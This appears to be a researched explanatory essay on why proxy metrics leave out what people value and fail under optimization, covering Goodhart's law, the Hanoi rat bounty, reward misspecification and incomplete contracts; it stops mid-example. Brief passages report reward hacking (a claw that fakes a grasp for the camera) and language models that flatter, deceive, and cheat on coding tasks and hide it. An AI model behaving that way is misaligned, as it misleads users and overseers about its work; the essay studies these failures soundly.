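# Structural errors in proxy objectives: what simple metrics leave out and why it matters under strong optimization

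## What is a proxy objective, and what is a structural error in one?

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people or machines try to raise in place of something harder to measure. The goal is what the designer values. Proxies are common because many goals, such as justice or the quality of a school, are hard to measure directly. Machine-learning systems depend on proxies especially heavily because they can learn only from targets expressed as numbers. A proxy has a structural error when it leaves out part of what the designer values or combines the parts wrongly. More accurate measurement would not fix this kind of error.

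Suppose an education ministry wants children to leave school well educated. That goal has many attributes, meaning aspects of the world that affect how well it is met: whether pupils can do fractions, follow an argument, write a clear letter, work with people they dislike, or want to read a book that nobody assigned. The ministry can't put a number on all of these, so it tracks a proxy, the average score on a yearly test of mathematics and reading. The score reflects whether pupils can do fractions but not whether they want to read, so wanting to read is an omitted attribute.

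This can work quite well for a while, because pupils who do well on the tested things tend to do well on many untested ones too. Little changes if the ministry only publishes the averages, but if it ties school budgets and headteachers' jobs to them, thousands of capable adults start looking for ways to raise scores. Optimization pressure is the total effort and capability applied to raising the proxy. It grows with the incentives, the optimizers' skill and the time they have had. At some point, further gains in the score may start to harm education itself, as a school drops music, then science, then any text longer than a test passage. Pushing the proxy past that point is called overoptimization.

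### Goodhart's law in two wordings

The standard reference for this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, it comes from a talk on "Problems of Monetary Management" at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Goodhart was discussing the then-new doctrine of monetary targeting, in which the authorities steer the economy by aiming at a figure for the money supply. In what he later called a throwaway remark, he suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Some technical writing still uses that wording, including *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023), which examines how prediction methods behave when their users rely on them for decisions.

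Proxies differ in how much optimization pressure they can withstand. Goodhart's own wording allows for this, because "tend to" and "pressure" both admit of degrees. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is easier to remember but misleading, because it ignores how hard people aim at the measure. Taken literally, it implies that every proxy in use is useless, since any proxy in use is a target. A reading test that holds up when the stakes are a line in the local newspaper may fail when everybody's salary depends on the results, and a better-designed test may hold up in both cases.

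A recent formal treatment makes the point almost by accident. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which analyses how developers train AI models on human preferences, repeats a version of the popular wording and then writes down a model in which the quality of the proxy is a dial:

$$r(x,z) = \alpha\, q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,z)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is an answer, and $r$ is the reward that training is meant to increase. The term $q$ is the answer's true acceptability, and $s$ is a spurious feature, one that is rewarded in the preference data but has no intrinsic tie to acceptability. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the reward is entirely spurious, to 1, where it is perfect.

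Suppose a flattering answer has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$, and a plain one has $q = 0.7$ and $s = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the flattering answer gets a higher reward, 0.72 against 0.50, although it is the worse answer. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the plain answer wins narrowly, 0.65 to 0.63. Both rewards are imperfect targets, but only the first ranks the worse answer higher. The crossover for this pair is at $\alpha = 0.875$, but it would differ for another pair, so no value of $\alpha$ is universally safe. The paper also constructs a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

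A spurious term is something in the reward that is not part of the goal, whereas an omitted attribute is part of the goal but missing from the proxy. Both are errors in what the proxy covers, so measuring the reward more precisely does not help with either.

### Three defects and a test for each

Advice to choose a better proxy is useful only to someone who knows what is wrong with the current one. Three defects account for much of what is wrong with proxies, and each has a question that helps to identify it.

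- Structural error: imagine that every reading of the metric is perfect. Would it still leave out something valued? A flawless score in mathematics and reading leaves out the wish to read. Watch time, which YouTube once used to rank videos, left out whether a video was any good.
- Limits to supervision: would a longer or closer look fix the problem? An examiner with ninety seconds per essay will reward length and tidy handwriting. Give her ten minutes and a colleague to check her marks, and much of that goes away. Reward models, the neural networks that developers train to predict human judgments and then use as proxies in training other models, can have the same defect if they are too small or had too little training.
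- Lack of adaptivity: was the metric sound at the start, and did circumstances or behavior then change while it stayed fixed? A reading test that reuses its passages is fine in the first year. By the fifth it measures memory for those passages.

The questions are useful mainly because they point to different repairs. Fixing a structural error requires measuring something else as well, which may be impossible. Limits to supervision can be addressed with more cameras, more hours or better judges, all of which cost money. Lack of adaptivity can be addressed by revising the metric from time to time, but this leads to proxy inflation. For example, pupils get better at a test's format, the ministry raises the pass mark, and pupils adapt again. Some critics of "teaching to the test" think rising median scores reflect this process, with pupils' skill at tests growing without a matching growth in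 learning.

The boundary between a structural error and a limit to supervision is less sharp than the questions make it look. In a well-known experiment, for example, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. Evaluators compared two short clips and chose the one in which the claw seemed closer to a grasp. The trained claw moved in front of the ball without grasping it, so that from the camera's position it appeared to be holding the ball.

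The evaluators asked the right question, whether the claw was grasping the ball, but answered it wrongly because the flat image didn't show depth. Another camera angle, a sharper picture or perhaps just more time with the footage would have revealed that the claw only appeared to grasp the ball, so the error is a case of limits to supervision.

But if someone describes the proxy as "looks like a grasp from this camera", even a perfect measurement of it leaves out whether the claw is touching anything, so by the same tests the error is now structural. Only the description of the experiment has changed, so the tests need a convention. A reasonable one is that when people are judging, the metric is the question they are trying to answer, and a wrong answer is an error of supervision. Under that convention, the claw example is a supervision error, as common sense suggests. The convention is strained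 when no feasible amount of looking would let anyone answer the question, because a judge who could never find out is not much different from a metric that leaves the matter out.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

The favourite historical example in this literature is harder to classify, and it has been retold so often that the facts need checking first.

In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi feared bubonic plague, which researchers had recently traced to rats and their fleas. Rats thrived in the sewers the French had just built. The city paid a small bounty for each rat, with the tail as proof. In the usual telling, residents then cut off tails and released the rats to breed, or bred rats themselves.

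Nearly everything known in English about the Hanoi rat hunt goes back to one historian, Michael Vann, who came across the records by chance in a French archive in the 1990s. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert 2018), he describes a file of 100 to 120 sheets with daily totals of dead rats by city district, running from spring to July 1902. The totals climb from about 500 to more than 20,000 in a day. The file included no explanation of the numbers, he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, and he spent years piecing the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records. His findings support the core of the story. After about three months the authorities noticed live rats without tails outside the city, then discovered rat farms in suburban villages and a smuggling trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. The evidence is much firmer than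 for the better-known story of a bounty on cobras in British India, which even writers who use it tend to introduce with the word "supposed".

Two details are less certain, and the first is the order of events. In the interview with Franceschini, the bounty starts in April 1902 and the enormous kill counts seem to follow from it. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, also based on a conversation with Vann, hired squads of rat-catchers do the killing first, with a peak of 20,114 on June 12, and the city only later extends the bounty to anyone who brings in a tail. If that order is right, the highest count in the story came from the hired squads and isn't evidence of rat farming.

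Many retellings also end with the bounty leaving Hanoi with more rats than before. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to be spending money on a scheme that was "actually increasing the number of rats", but he gave no count of live rats. Archival evidence supports the farming and smuggling. A net increase is plausible, but the evidence for it is his remark in that interview.

The error in counting rat tails is structural, because a clerk who counted them perfectly still would not have known whether the rats were dead, whether they had ever lived in Hanoi, or how many others were breeding in the sewers.

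It is also partly a failure of supervision. City hall asked for tails because nobody wanted thousands of carcasses in the centre of town. Requiring whole carcasses would have stopped people from cutting off tails and releasing the animals, and closer inspection outside the city eventually uncovered the farms.

The metric also stayed the same when people's behavior changed. Before anyone paid for tails, people had no reason to farm rats, and a severed tail was fair evidence of a dead rat. Within about three months, a tail was no longer fair evidence of that.

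So all three answers are yes, but the choice between them matters because they lead to very different repairs. Requiring carcasses stops one trick, but farmers and smugglers can still get paid by handing in whole rats. Changing the rule after three months stops the farms that officials have found, but people can then look for ways to exploit the new rule. Only a payment tied to how many rats were left in the city would have matched what the administration cared about, and there was no obvious way to count them.

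### Four ways for the link to break

The best-known classification in this area sorts something else. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they ask by what mechanism it collapses. They imagine a regulator who would like to choose among states of the world $s$ according to the goal $G(s)$ but can see only a proxy $M(s)$. The regulator sets a threshold $c$ and allows only states with $M(s) \geq c$. Raising $c$ increases the pressure. They then describe four mechanisms (the names are Garrabrant's, from an earlier essay):

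- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy values also means choosing the highest noise, so the winners are predictably worse than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact.
- Extremal: pressure pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Either the relationship was a simplification that fitted ordinary cases, or the world really does work differently out there.
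- Causal: the regulator stops merely selecting and intervenes, and the intervention changes the causal path that connected proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, brings about the collapse.

Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure requires someone to act on the system, and adversarial failure requires a second party with a stake in the outcome. The list does not describe what the proxy includes. A proxy could cover everything the designer values and still fail regressionally because its readings are noisy.

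A single omission can also cause all four kinds of failure, depending on how people use the scores. Suppose the ministry's test does not cover the ability to tackle an unfamiliar problem. The failure is regressional if the ministry picks the top one percent of scorers for a science academy. Those pupils will probably be better than average at unfamiliar problems, but by less than their scores suggest, because some got in on good memory or luck. The failure is extremal if a school drills its pupils for six hours a day, because that takes it outside the range of ordinary schools in which scores and problem-solving went together.

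Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with two correlated tests. If a teacher trains the general skill of taking tests, this changes one of the traits that made the same pupils do well on both, and the remaining correlation is likely to be lower than before. They argue that pushing harder can achieve less than pushing moderately, though the pupils need not end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. A school whose budget depends on its average score might also encourage its weakest pupils to stay at home on the day of the test. This failure is adversarial because it involves two parties with different aims.

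Sometimes the mechanism depends only on who is acting. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes the grades. This is causal failure by manipulation of the metric if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial failure if the teacher works under somebody else's metric. Manheim and Garrabrant also class Campbell's law as adversarial. This law, which is similar to Goodhart's law but comes from social science, holds that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

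Hanoi fits a subtype that they name after the cobras. The regulator offers an incentive, so that the agent's new goal is the old one plus the regulator's metric:

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

The agent then finds and changes some cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator designed the scheme. In Hanoi, that cause was people breeding rats, which had been so rare that officials had no reason to think about it. This account describes the failure well but is less help in repairing it, which requires going back to what counting tails leaves out.

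### Misweighting, ontology, scope, and the trouble with categories

A third scheme compares the contents of the two objectives directly, so it is closer to the idea of a structural error. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI agents on proxy rewards in several simulated environments and scored them on the true reward, which this report calls the goal. They sort the differences between proxy and true reward into three kinds and illustrate them with road traffic.

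In misweighting, the proxy and the true reward contain the same attributes but weight them differently. For example, a city cares about both commute time and acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, but the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. In ontological misspecification, the two use different quantities to capture the same concept. Mean vehicle speed can stand in for short commutes, but keeping cars from joining a motorway raises the mean speed while making the waiting drivers' commutes longer. In scope misspecification, the proxy covers a restricted domain. For example, a city monitors speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, and congestion moves to the side streets.

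All three would usually pass the test for a structural error, since perfect readings of highway speed do not help drivers stuck on a side street. The categories overlap, though. Monitoring only the highways amounts to giving the side streets a weight of zero, which makes scope a special case of misweighting. It also resembles a limit to supervision, because the city left out the side streets to save money and monitoring more roads would include them. A plain omission, where the designer values something the proxy has no term for, is a misweighting if zero counts as a weight and otherwise fits none of the three categories.

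Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their four mechanisms often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original essay, argues that it is very hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or cover everything, because the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically while the adversarial type is defined by agents and their goals. It also calls the adversarial category good but extremely broad compared with the others, and tentatively tries to subdivide it. A stronger objection is that regressional failure may not belong under Goodhart's law at all. If height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, picking players by height will miss the best player, but height was just as imperfect a guide before, so no regularity has collapsed. This objection seems right as a reading of Goodhart's sentence, but it matters less to someone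 deciding how far to trust a high score, because they will be disappointed either way.

Manheim accepts part of this in his reply. He agrees that the adversarial category was always the least clear, and points to later work in which he argues that every multi-agent failure is really one of the single-agent types, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure but not how it happened, and a single case can be both adversarial and extremal.

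A rival scheme tries to remove the overlap by starting from one principle. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, writing up a colleague's ideas, traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about causes. The optimizer can be wrong about which variables influence which, about the form of that influence, or about the random part. This conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant, who hold that causal failure does not require any misunderstanding, because the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, building enough windmills in one place slows the wind that the site was chosen for. Mateusz answers that, strictly speaking, an intervention cannot break a correct causal diagram. If it seems to, the diagram left something out, such as the effect of windmills on wind. Much of this dispute is about what counts as knowing the relationship,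 and one could make the same decisions about the windmills under either account.

The scheme can confuse readers because Mateusz uses "structural error" for a wrong belief about which variables influence which. Medical researchers who aim drugs at the plaques found in Alzheimer's disease would be making this kind of error if the plaques turned out to be a symptom rather than a cause. A structural error in a proxy is a defect in what the proxy covers or how it combines its parts, and it can exist without any false belief. The ministry's officials may understand how drilling affects a child's wish to read, but the test has no question about that, and the schools are still paid based on the test.

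## Why do simple metrics leave out so much of what people value?

The ministry's test would probably omit the desire to read even if careful officials designed it. Some of what officials value has no simpler equivalent that a test could measure instead. Some of it would cost too much to measure, some concerns situations that nobody has thought of, and more is lost each time one office passes a target down to the next. These causes are independent, so fixing one does not fix the others.

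### Values that do not reduce to one another

The best-known argument that human values are too numerous for a simple formula comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument can start from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry that sets out Yudkowsky's position, holds that such a list can't be shortened, although a long tradition argues that people want everything on it for the sake of one thing, usually happiness. Many of the items also lack a short definition that would separate the valuable form from a worthless imitation, so nobody could write the whole list as a page of computer code.

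Yudkowsky points out in *Fake Utility Functions* that a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, can have as many terms as its author likes. A complete objective is therefore mathematically possible, but its terms are difficult to supply. He describes human values as having high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that reproduced them would be long.

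A long list of values would matter less if it followed from a few principles. Truth-finding seems to work that way. A system that learns to answer many different problems correctly picks up general methods that carry over to new ones, much as humans worked out general relativity with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *Complexity of value* claims that values have no such core of principles. If that is right, a metric that gives good results in three familiar situations may omit what matters in a fourth.

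In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a powerful mind that has almost all human values but lacks one. His main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Without it, the mind might find the single best experience available and replay it forever. In another example, the mind values the feelings that go with discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It ends up feeling that it has made great discoveries without making any. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, a future full of real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

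Putting boredom back would take more than one extra line. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reproduces a summary of another Yudkowsky essay that explains why. People don't want to get bored with breathing, but they do want to get bored with playing the same level of the same video game, even if the pixels change color. A rule against all repetition would forbid breathing, while a rule that each game must differ somehow from the last would allow endless replays with slightly different colors.

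Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind would not necessarily develop human boredom just because boredom is useful, since efficient exploration stops once it no longer helps. A diner with a thousand dinners ahead might try forty restaurants and then eat the other 960 dinners at the best one. This diner tries new places only to find good dinners, whereas people also want novelty for its own sake.

A short metric might capture the long list of things people value if they all served one simple purpose, but they don't serve one in the way a machine's parts do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, rated positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, but its purpose was just to win. Engineers could throw away those parts and build equally good ones from the purpose alone. Deep Blue's purpose came from its engineers, whereas the nearest thing to an outside purpose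 for human values is reproduction, which natural selection favoured. Few people would say that a world with more children and no friendship had kept what mattered.

Yudkowsky claims that human values are many and don't reduce to one another. He also claims that losing a single value can destroy almost everything worthwhile, though he says this is true of only some values. This second claim is about minds powerful enough to remake the future, and he supports it with thought experiments. Only the first claim is needed to explain why simple metrics leave things out. It isn't proven either, since *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can settle it without first establishing what makes a value judgment correct.

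Even a complete list would not settle how to weigh its items. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* cites theorems from ethics that appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all our strong intuitions. The ministry faces a more modest version of this problem. Even with perfect measures of musical ability and arithmetic, it would have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a wrong decision would be a case of misweighting.

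Despite his pessimistic examples, Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, that the problem is solvable, though not simply. He suggests that the wise strategy is for AI systems to learn human values in detail and inherit them.

### Attributes that are costly or impossible to measure

Suppose a hedonist, who believes that only pleasure matters, runs the ministry. For her the whole list reduces to one item, but she still has no instrument that measures the pleasure in a classroom.

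In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth attributes incomplete proxies mainly to the limits of measurement. His example is health, which depends on many things that are hard to measure, while steps are easy to count. He calls a metric like step count a subset proxy because it responds to only some of the attributes that matter.

Simple metrics leave out some things only because measuring them costs too much. If the ministry wanted inspectors to talk to each of 600,000 pupils for half an hour about what they read, it would need 300,000 hours of interviews, or nearly 190 inspectors working full time for a year. Other things can't be measured in time, however much the ministry spends. It has to fund next year's schools long before it can find out whether today's twelve-year-olds will read for pleasure at forty.

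People also have information they can't use. Economists call something non-contractible if nobody can observe it, or if the parties can observe it but can't prove it to whoever enforces their agreement. A headteacher may be able to tell which class is full of curious children after watching for ten minutes. But if the ministry paid for curiosity based on headteachers' reports, every headteacher would have a reason to exaggerate. Test scores remain in use partly because outsiders can check them.

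Leaving out a costly attribute can be a reasonable choice. Neth sets out the comparison with two quantities. Let $u$ be true utility, $s_0$ the present state of affairs and $s^*$ the state that results from maximizing the proxy. Then

$$\ell_1 = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*), \qquad \ell_2 = u(s_0) - u(s^*)$$

The first loss, $\ell_1$, is how much worse it is to maximize the proxy than to maximize the goal. The second is how much worse it is to maximize the proxy than to do nothing. If finding and maximizing the true utility function involves a loss of $c$, it beats maximizing the proxy whenever $c$ is less than $\ell_1$.

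Suppose the best possible school system is worth 100, the present one 80, and the one that results from maximizing test scores 70. Then $\ell_1$ is 30 and $\ell_2$ is 10. If full measurement reduces the value of the best system by 15, the ministry should do it and end up with 85. If it reduces the value by 25, the result is 75, which is better than maximizing test scores but worse than the 80 the ministry would keep by leaving the schools alone. However, the ministry would need much of the knowledge it lacks to estimate these figures accurately, because they depend on true utility.

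### Cases that nobody can list in advance

Even if a ministry could measure everything it had thought of, its metrics would leave out whatever it had overlooked. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem for decades in work on incomplete contracts between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. In practice, almost nobody can write a complete contingent contract, which would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world and so make the agent's interests match the principal's exactly.

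*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday for $200. The order leaves out two exceptions the parties probably intended, though it looks complete. The farmer wouldn't have to deliver if a hurricane had destroyed the crop, and the buyer wouldn't have to pay for rotten peas.

Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to AI, where the reward function corresponds to the contract. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and at some point they stop trying because more effort doesn't seem worthwhile. Just as contracts omit terms that no court could enforce, reward functions omit rewards that engineers don't yet know how to make a system learn from. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may sign a thin contract and plan to renegotiate it, and an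 AI developer can likewise release a system with a rough reward and revise it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this developer chooses to accept the risks of a misaligned system in the meantime. They regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, so the useful task is to design the best incomplete reward.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and reputation help fill them. A court can require food to be fit to eat even if the contract leaves that out. Most disputes never reach court, because farmers and buyers share customs about what is fair and a farmer who sends rotten peas loses customers. A bare reward function has no such backing. A training algorithm pushes the system towards whatever raises the reward, without checking whether that is what the designer meant.

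Gaps are also harder to see in a reward function than in a contract. If a contract has no hurricane clause, both parties can discover this by reading it. But a reward function returns a number for every state it covers, including states its designer never imagined, and the numbers for those states look no different from the numbers for states the designer considered carefully.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs this backing just as a human agent does, even if it starts with no interests of its own, because a conflict of interest arises as soon as its stated reward differs from what people value. The system then acts to increase its own reward, and people act to increase theirs, even at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic", to distinguish them from hypothetical systems that might rewrite their own rewards or manipulate their designers.

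*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A complete contract for such a model would need the right reward for every possible pairing of a prompt with an answer. If a model chooses from 50,000 word fragments at each step, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-fragment answers to a single prompt. A short rule such as "Never reveal a password" can cover all of them without listing each one. But the rule also applies to cases its author never pictured, such as a widow trying to get into her late husband's photo album.

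### What delegation adds

Suppose a firm wants to be profitable over the long term. Its managers can't hand that goal to the sales department, so they ask for sales and track the quarterly volume. The sales department needs potential customers, so it asks its representatives for calls and counts how many each one makes. Each step is sensible, but sales volume leaves out what the sales cost and whether the customers will come back, and the number of calls leaves out whether the person called was interested.

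A representative who makes 100 careful calls a week and succeeds with 5 percent of them wins 5 customers. If the firm starts rewarding calls, she may hurry through 250 of them, succeed with only 1 percent and win 2.5 customers on average. Her recorded performance rises by 150 percent while the number of customers she wins halves. She would need a 2 percent success rate on 250 calls to win 5 customers.

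Subgoals mislead when the goal is not the sum of its parts. If profit were simply the sales team's contribution plus the repair team's, and neither team's work affected the other's, each could maximize its own part and the total would be as high as possible. The number of customers won doesn't divide up like this. It is a product,

$$\text{customers} = N \times p(N)$$

where $N$ is the number of calls and $p(N)$ is the success rate, which falls as the calls get shorter. If $p$ stayed constant, counting calls would be a perfectly good way to raise the number of customers. Whole departments can interact in the same way, as when salespeople meet their target by promising repairs that the repair team has no time to do.

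The correlation with the original goal also weakens with each step, even before anyone responds to the incentive. Suppose that across similar firms, profit and sales have a correlation of 0.8, as do sales and calls. If calls are related to profit only through sales, the correlation between profit and calls is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

One way to avoid the chain of targets is to sell the project to the agent. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, the agent pays a lump sum up front and keeps all the returns, so she has every reason to choose the most productive action. If the firm sold a representative the rights to a territory, for example, she would have no reason to hurry her calls. This works only if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk, and if the returns come in a form she can keep, usually money. A ministry can't sell a headteacher the value of her pupils' education,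 because most of that value goes to the pupils.

### Neth's dilemma

In decision theory, people should maximize a utility function, but the theory doesn't specify which one. Neth argues that both broad and narrow functions cause problems. A broad function depends on many features of the world, which may make it a plausible account of what people value but also makes it impossible to write down and use. A narrow function depends on a few features, such as money, so people can write it down. But if the omitted features matter enough, maximizing it eventually makes things worse by the standard of the broad function, although Neth accepts that pursuing it often improves matters for a while. He directs the argument at anyone who makes decisions by maximizing a fixed metric, and he names cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

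One possible solution is to do without an explicit utility function. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximizing some utility function. One such axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. So a person could, in principle, follow a broad utility function without writing it down. Neth objects that the axioms require only consistency, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

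Neth also doesn't think it helps to have the system learn people's preferences. Under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function, so in his view it is no easier than constructing a proxy. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the equivalence shows that the two tasks are equally hard, but not that they are very hard. If a machine could learn people's preferences from examples, it would have a broad utility function that nobody had to write, and the first half of the dilemma would no longer hold.

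### Can a machine learn what nobody can write down?

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this had largely happened with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. He is arguing against MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, who had long used parables about wishes to explain why AI is dangerous. In one, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her survival and her health. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good or bad.

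Barnett claims that GPT-4 understands human values and also gives its judgments openly, so people can query it about any outcome they can describe. A system that understood human values but lied or stayed silent would be of no use to a designer. He expected later models to provide a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that designers should have machines learn values rather than program them by hand, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 2011. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early.

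The MIRI researchers reply that they never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting it to act on them. One of their comparisons is to contraception, which people kept using after they learned that sex evolved for reproduction. Similarly, training can give a model accurate information about what people value while optimizing it for something else.

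Barnett accepts this distinction and says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. He complains that MIRI used to present specifying values as a second hard problem, and argues that this problem has turned out to be easier than they suggested. His evidence for the historical point is good. He quotes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, blames a flooded workshop on an objective that "left out a bunch of other terms" that its author cared about. The objective in that example has a problem of omission, even if other things might also go wrong.

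Learned values address some of the reasons for omission better than others. They considerably weaken the claim that human values are too complicated for any machine to represent. They also help with cases that nobody listed, since a model familiar with ordinary customs could fill some gaps as a court does, for example by pointing out that the buyer shouldn't have to pay for rotten peas. They help less with measurement, because a model that knows how much a love of reading matters still can't tell which of 600,000 children have it unless someone collects the information. Knowing what matters also doesn't by itself change what an organization counts, as with the sales representative who knew all along that hurried calls lose customers.

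The two sides still disagree in more recent writing. In a restatement a year after the essay, Barnett says that the old fear of machines rigidly pursuing a flawed goal does not fit current language models well, because they usually act as their users intend. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* still lists translating complex human values into reward functions as an unsolved problem. Neth (2026) points to models that flatter and deceive because users reward them for it, and to models that cheat on programming tasks and hide it.

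These observations are compatible, because Barnett describes what models can judge and how they usually behave, while Neth describes what happens when training rewards something narrower than good judgment. A developer could try using a model's judgments as the reward. Barnett's evidence makes that reasonable to try, but it comes mostly from ordinary questions and instructions, and training on those judgments would reward a system for finding the unusual cases in which they are wrong.

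## Why does an omission matter more as optimization gets stronger?

*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), explains why an incomplete objective can be dangerous. When a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.

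Optimization can push a variable to an extreme even if the objective doesn't depend on it, because changing that variable can improve something the objective does measure. Suppose someone chooses a car only by its price. If every color costs the same, she will end up with an arbitrary color. She will also end up with thin seats, a small engine and no air conditioning. She has nothing against comfortable seats, but they add to the price, so she will choose a cheaper car without them.

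The omitted variables that go to extremes are the ones that use up something the objective needs. Rohin Shah, who writes the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, explains in discussing Russell's remark that the system takes the resources that supported an omitted attribute and uses them elsewhere. For example, a school that the ministry judges only on mathematics and reading may cut music because it takes up three hours a week that could go to test practice.

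### A model with a limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They describe the state of the world as a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People want more of each, so true utility $u(s)$ rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. However, each attribute also uses up resources such as money, time or attention. Let $R(s)$ be the amount by which a state exceeds the available budget, so that only states with $R(s) \leq 0$ are affordable. Each attribute also has a lower bound $b_i$, or floor. The feasible set contains every state that meets both conditions:

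$$S = \{\, s : R(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \geq b_i \ \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

Its outer edge, where the budget is fully used, is the frontier.

The proxy $\hat{u}$ depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. An optimizer changes the world bit by bit, within the feasible set, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the optimizer works or which route it takes. The model has no error in measuring the proxy's attributes, so any failure in it is structural.

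Their Theorem 1 is a precise version of Russell's remark. If the optimizer settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

Suppose the optimizer has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute, such as music, is still above its floor. Cutting music slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, because music isn't in it. Using the freed budget on an attribute that is in the proxy, such as mathematics, would raise the proxy value without exceeding the budget. So the original state didn't have the highest possible proxy value, and the optimizer would not have settled there. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, however little of it remains above its floor.

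Russell wrote "often", but Theorem 1 has no exceptions because all attributes in its model draw on the same budget. Outside the model, some things that people value use almost none of the resources that the measured goal needs. For example, teachers can greet children by name without losing practice time, so a drive for higher scores does not have to end the habit.

Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that people value what is in the proxy. Suppose the goal depends only on $x$, and the proxy is a different attribute, $y$, that has correlated with $x$ in the past. If the two compete for resources, maximizing $y$ still drives $x$ to its minimum. This helps explain why a correlation can be strong for years and then disappear when someone relies on it. Schools with high test scores may also have had good music departments, perhaps because both benefited from good headteachers,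 but a school can still cut music to raise its scores.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may even be right, if people value what they gain more than what they lose.

### Unused capacity, good trades and bad trades

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of users' engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers settle for a proxy made up of revenue and engagement quality:

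$$u = A + B + C + D, \qquad \hat{u} = A + B, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \leq 100$$

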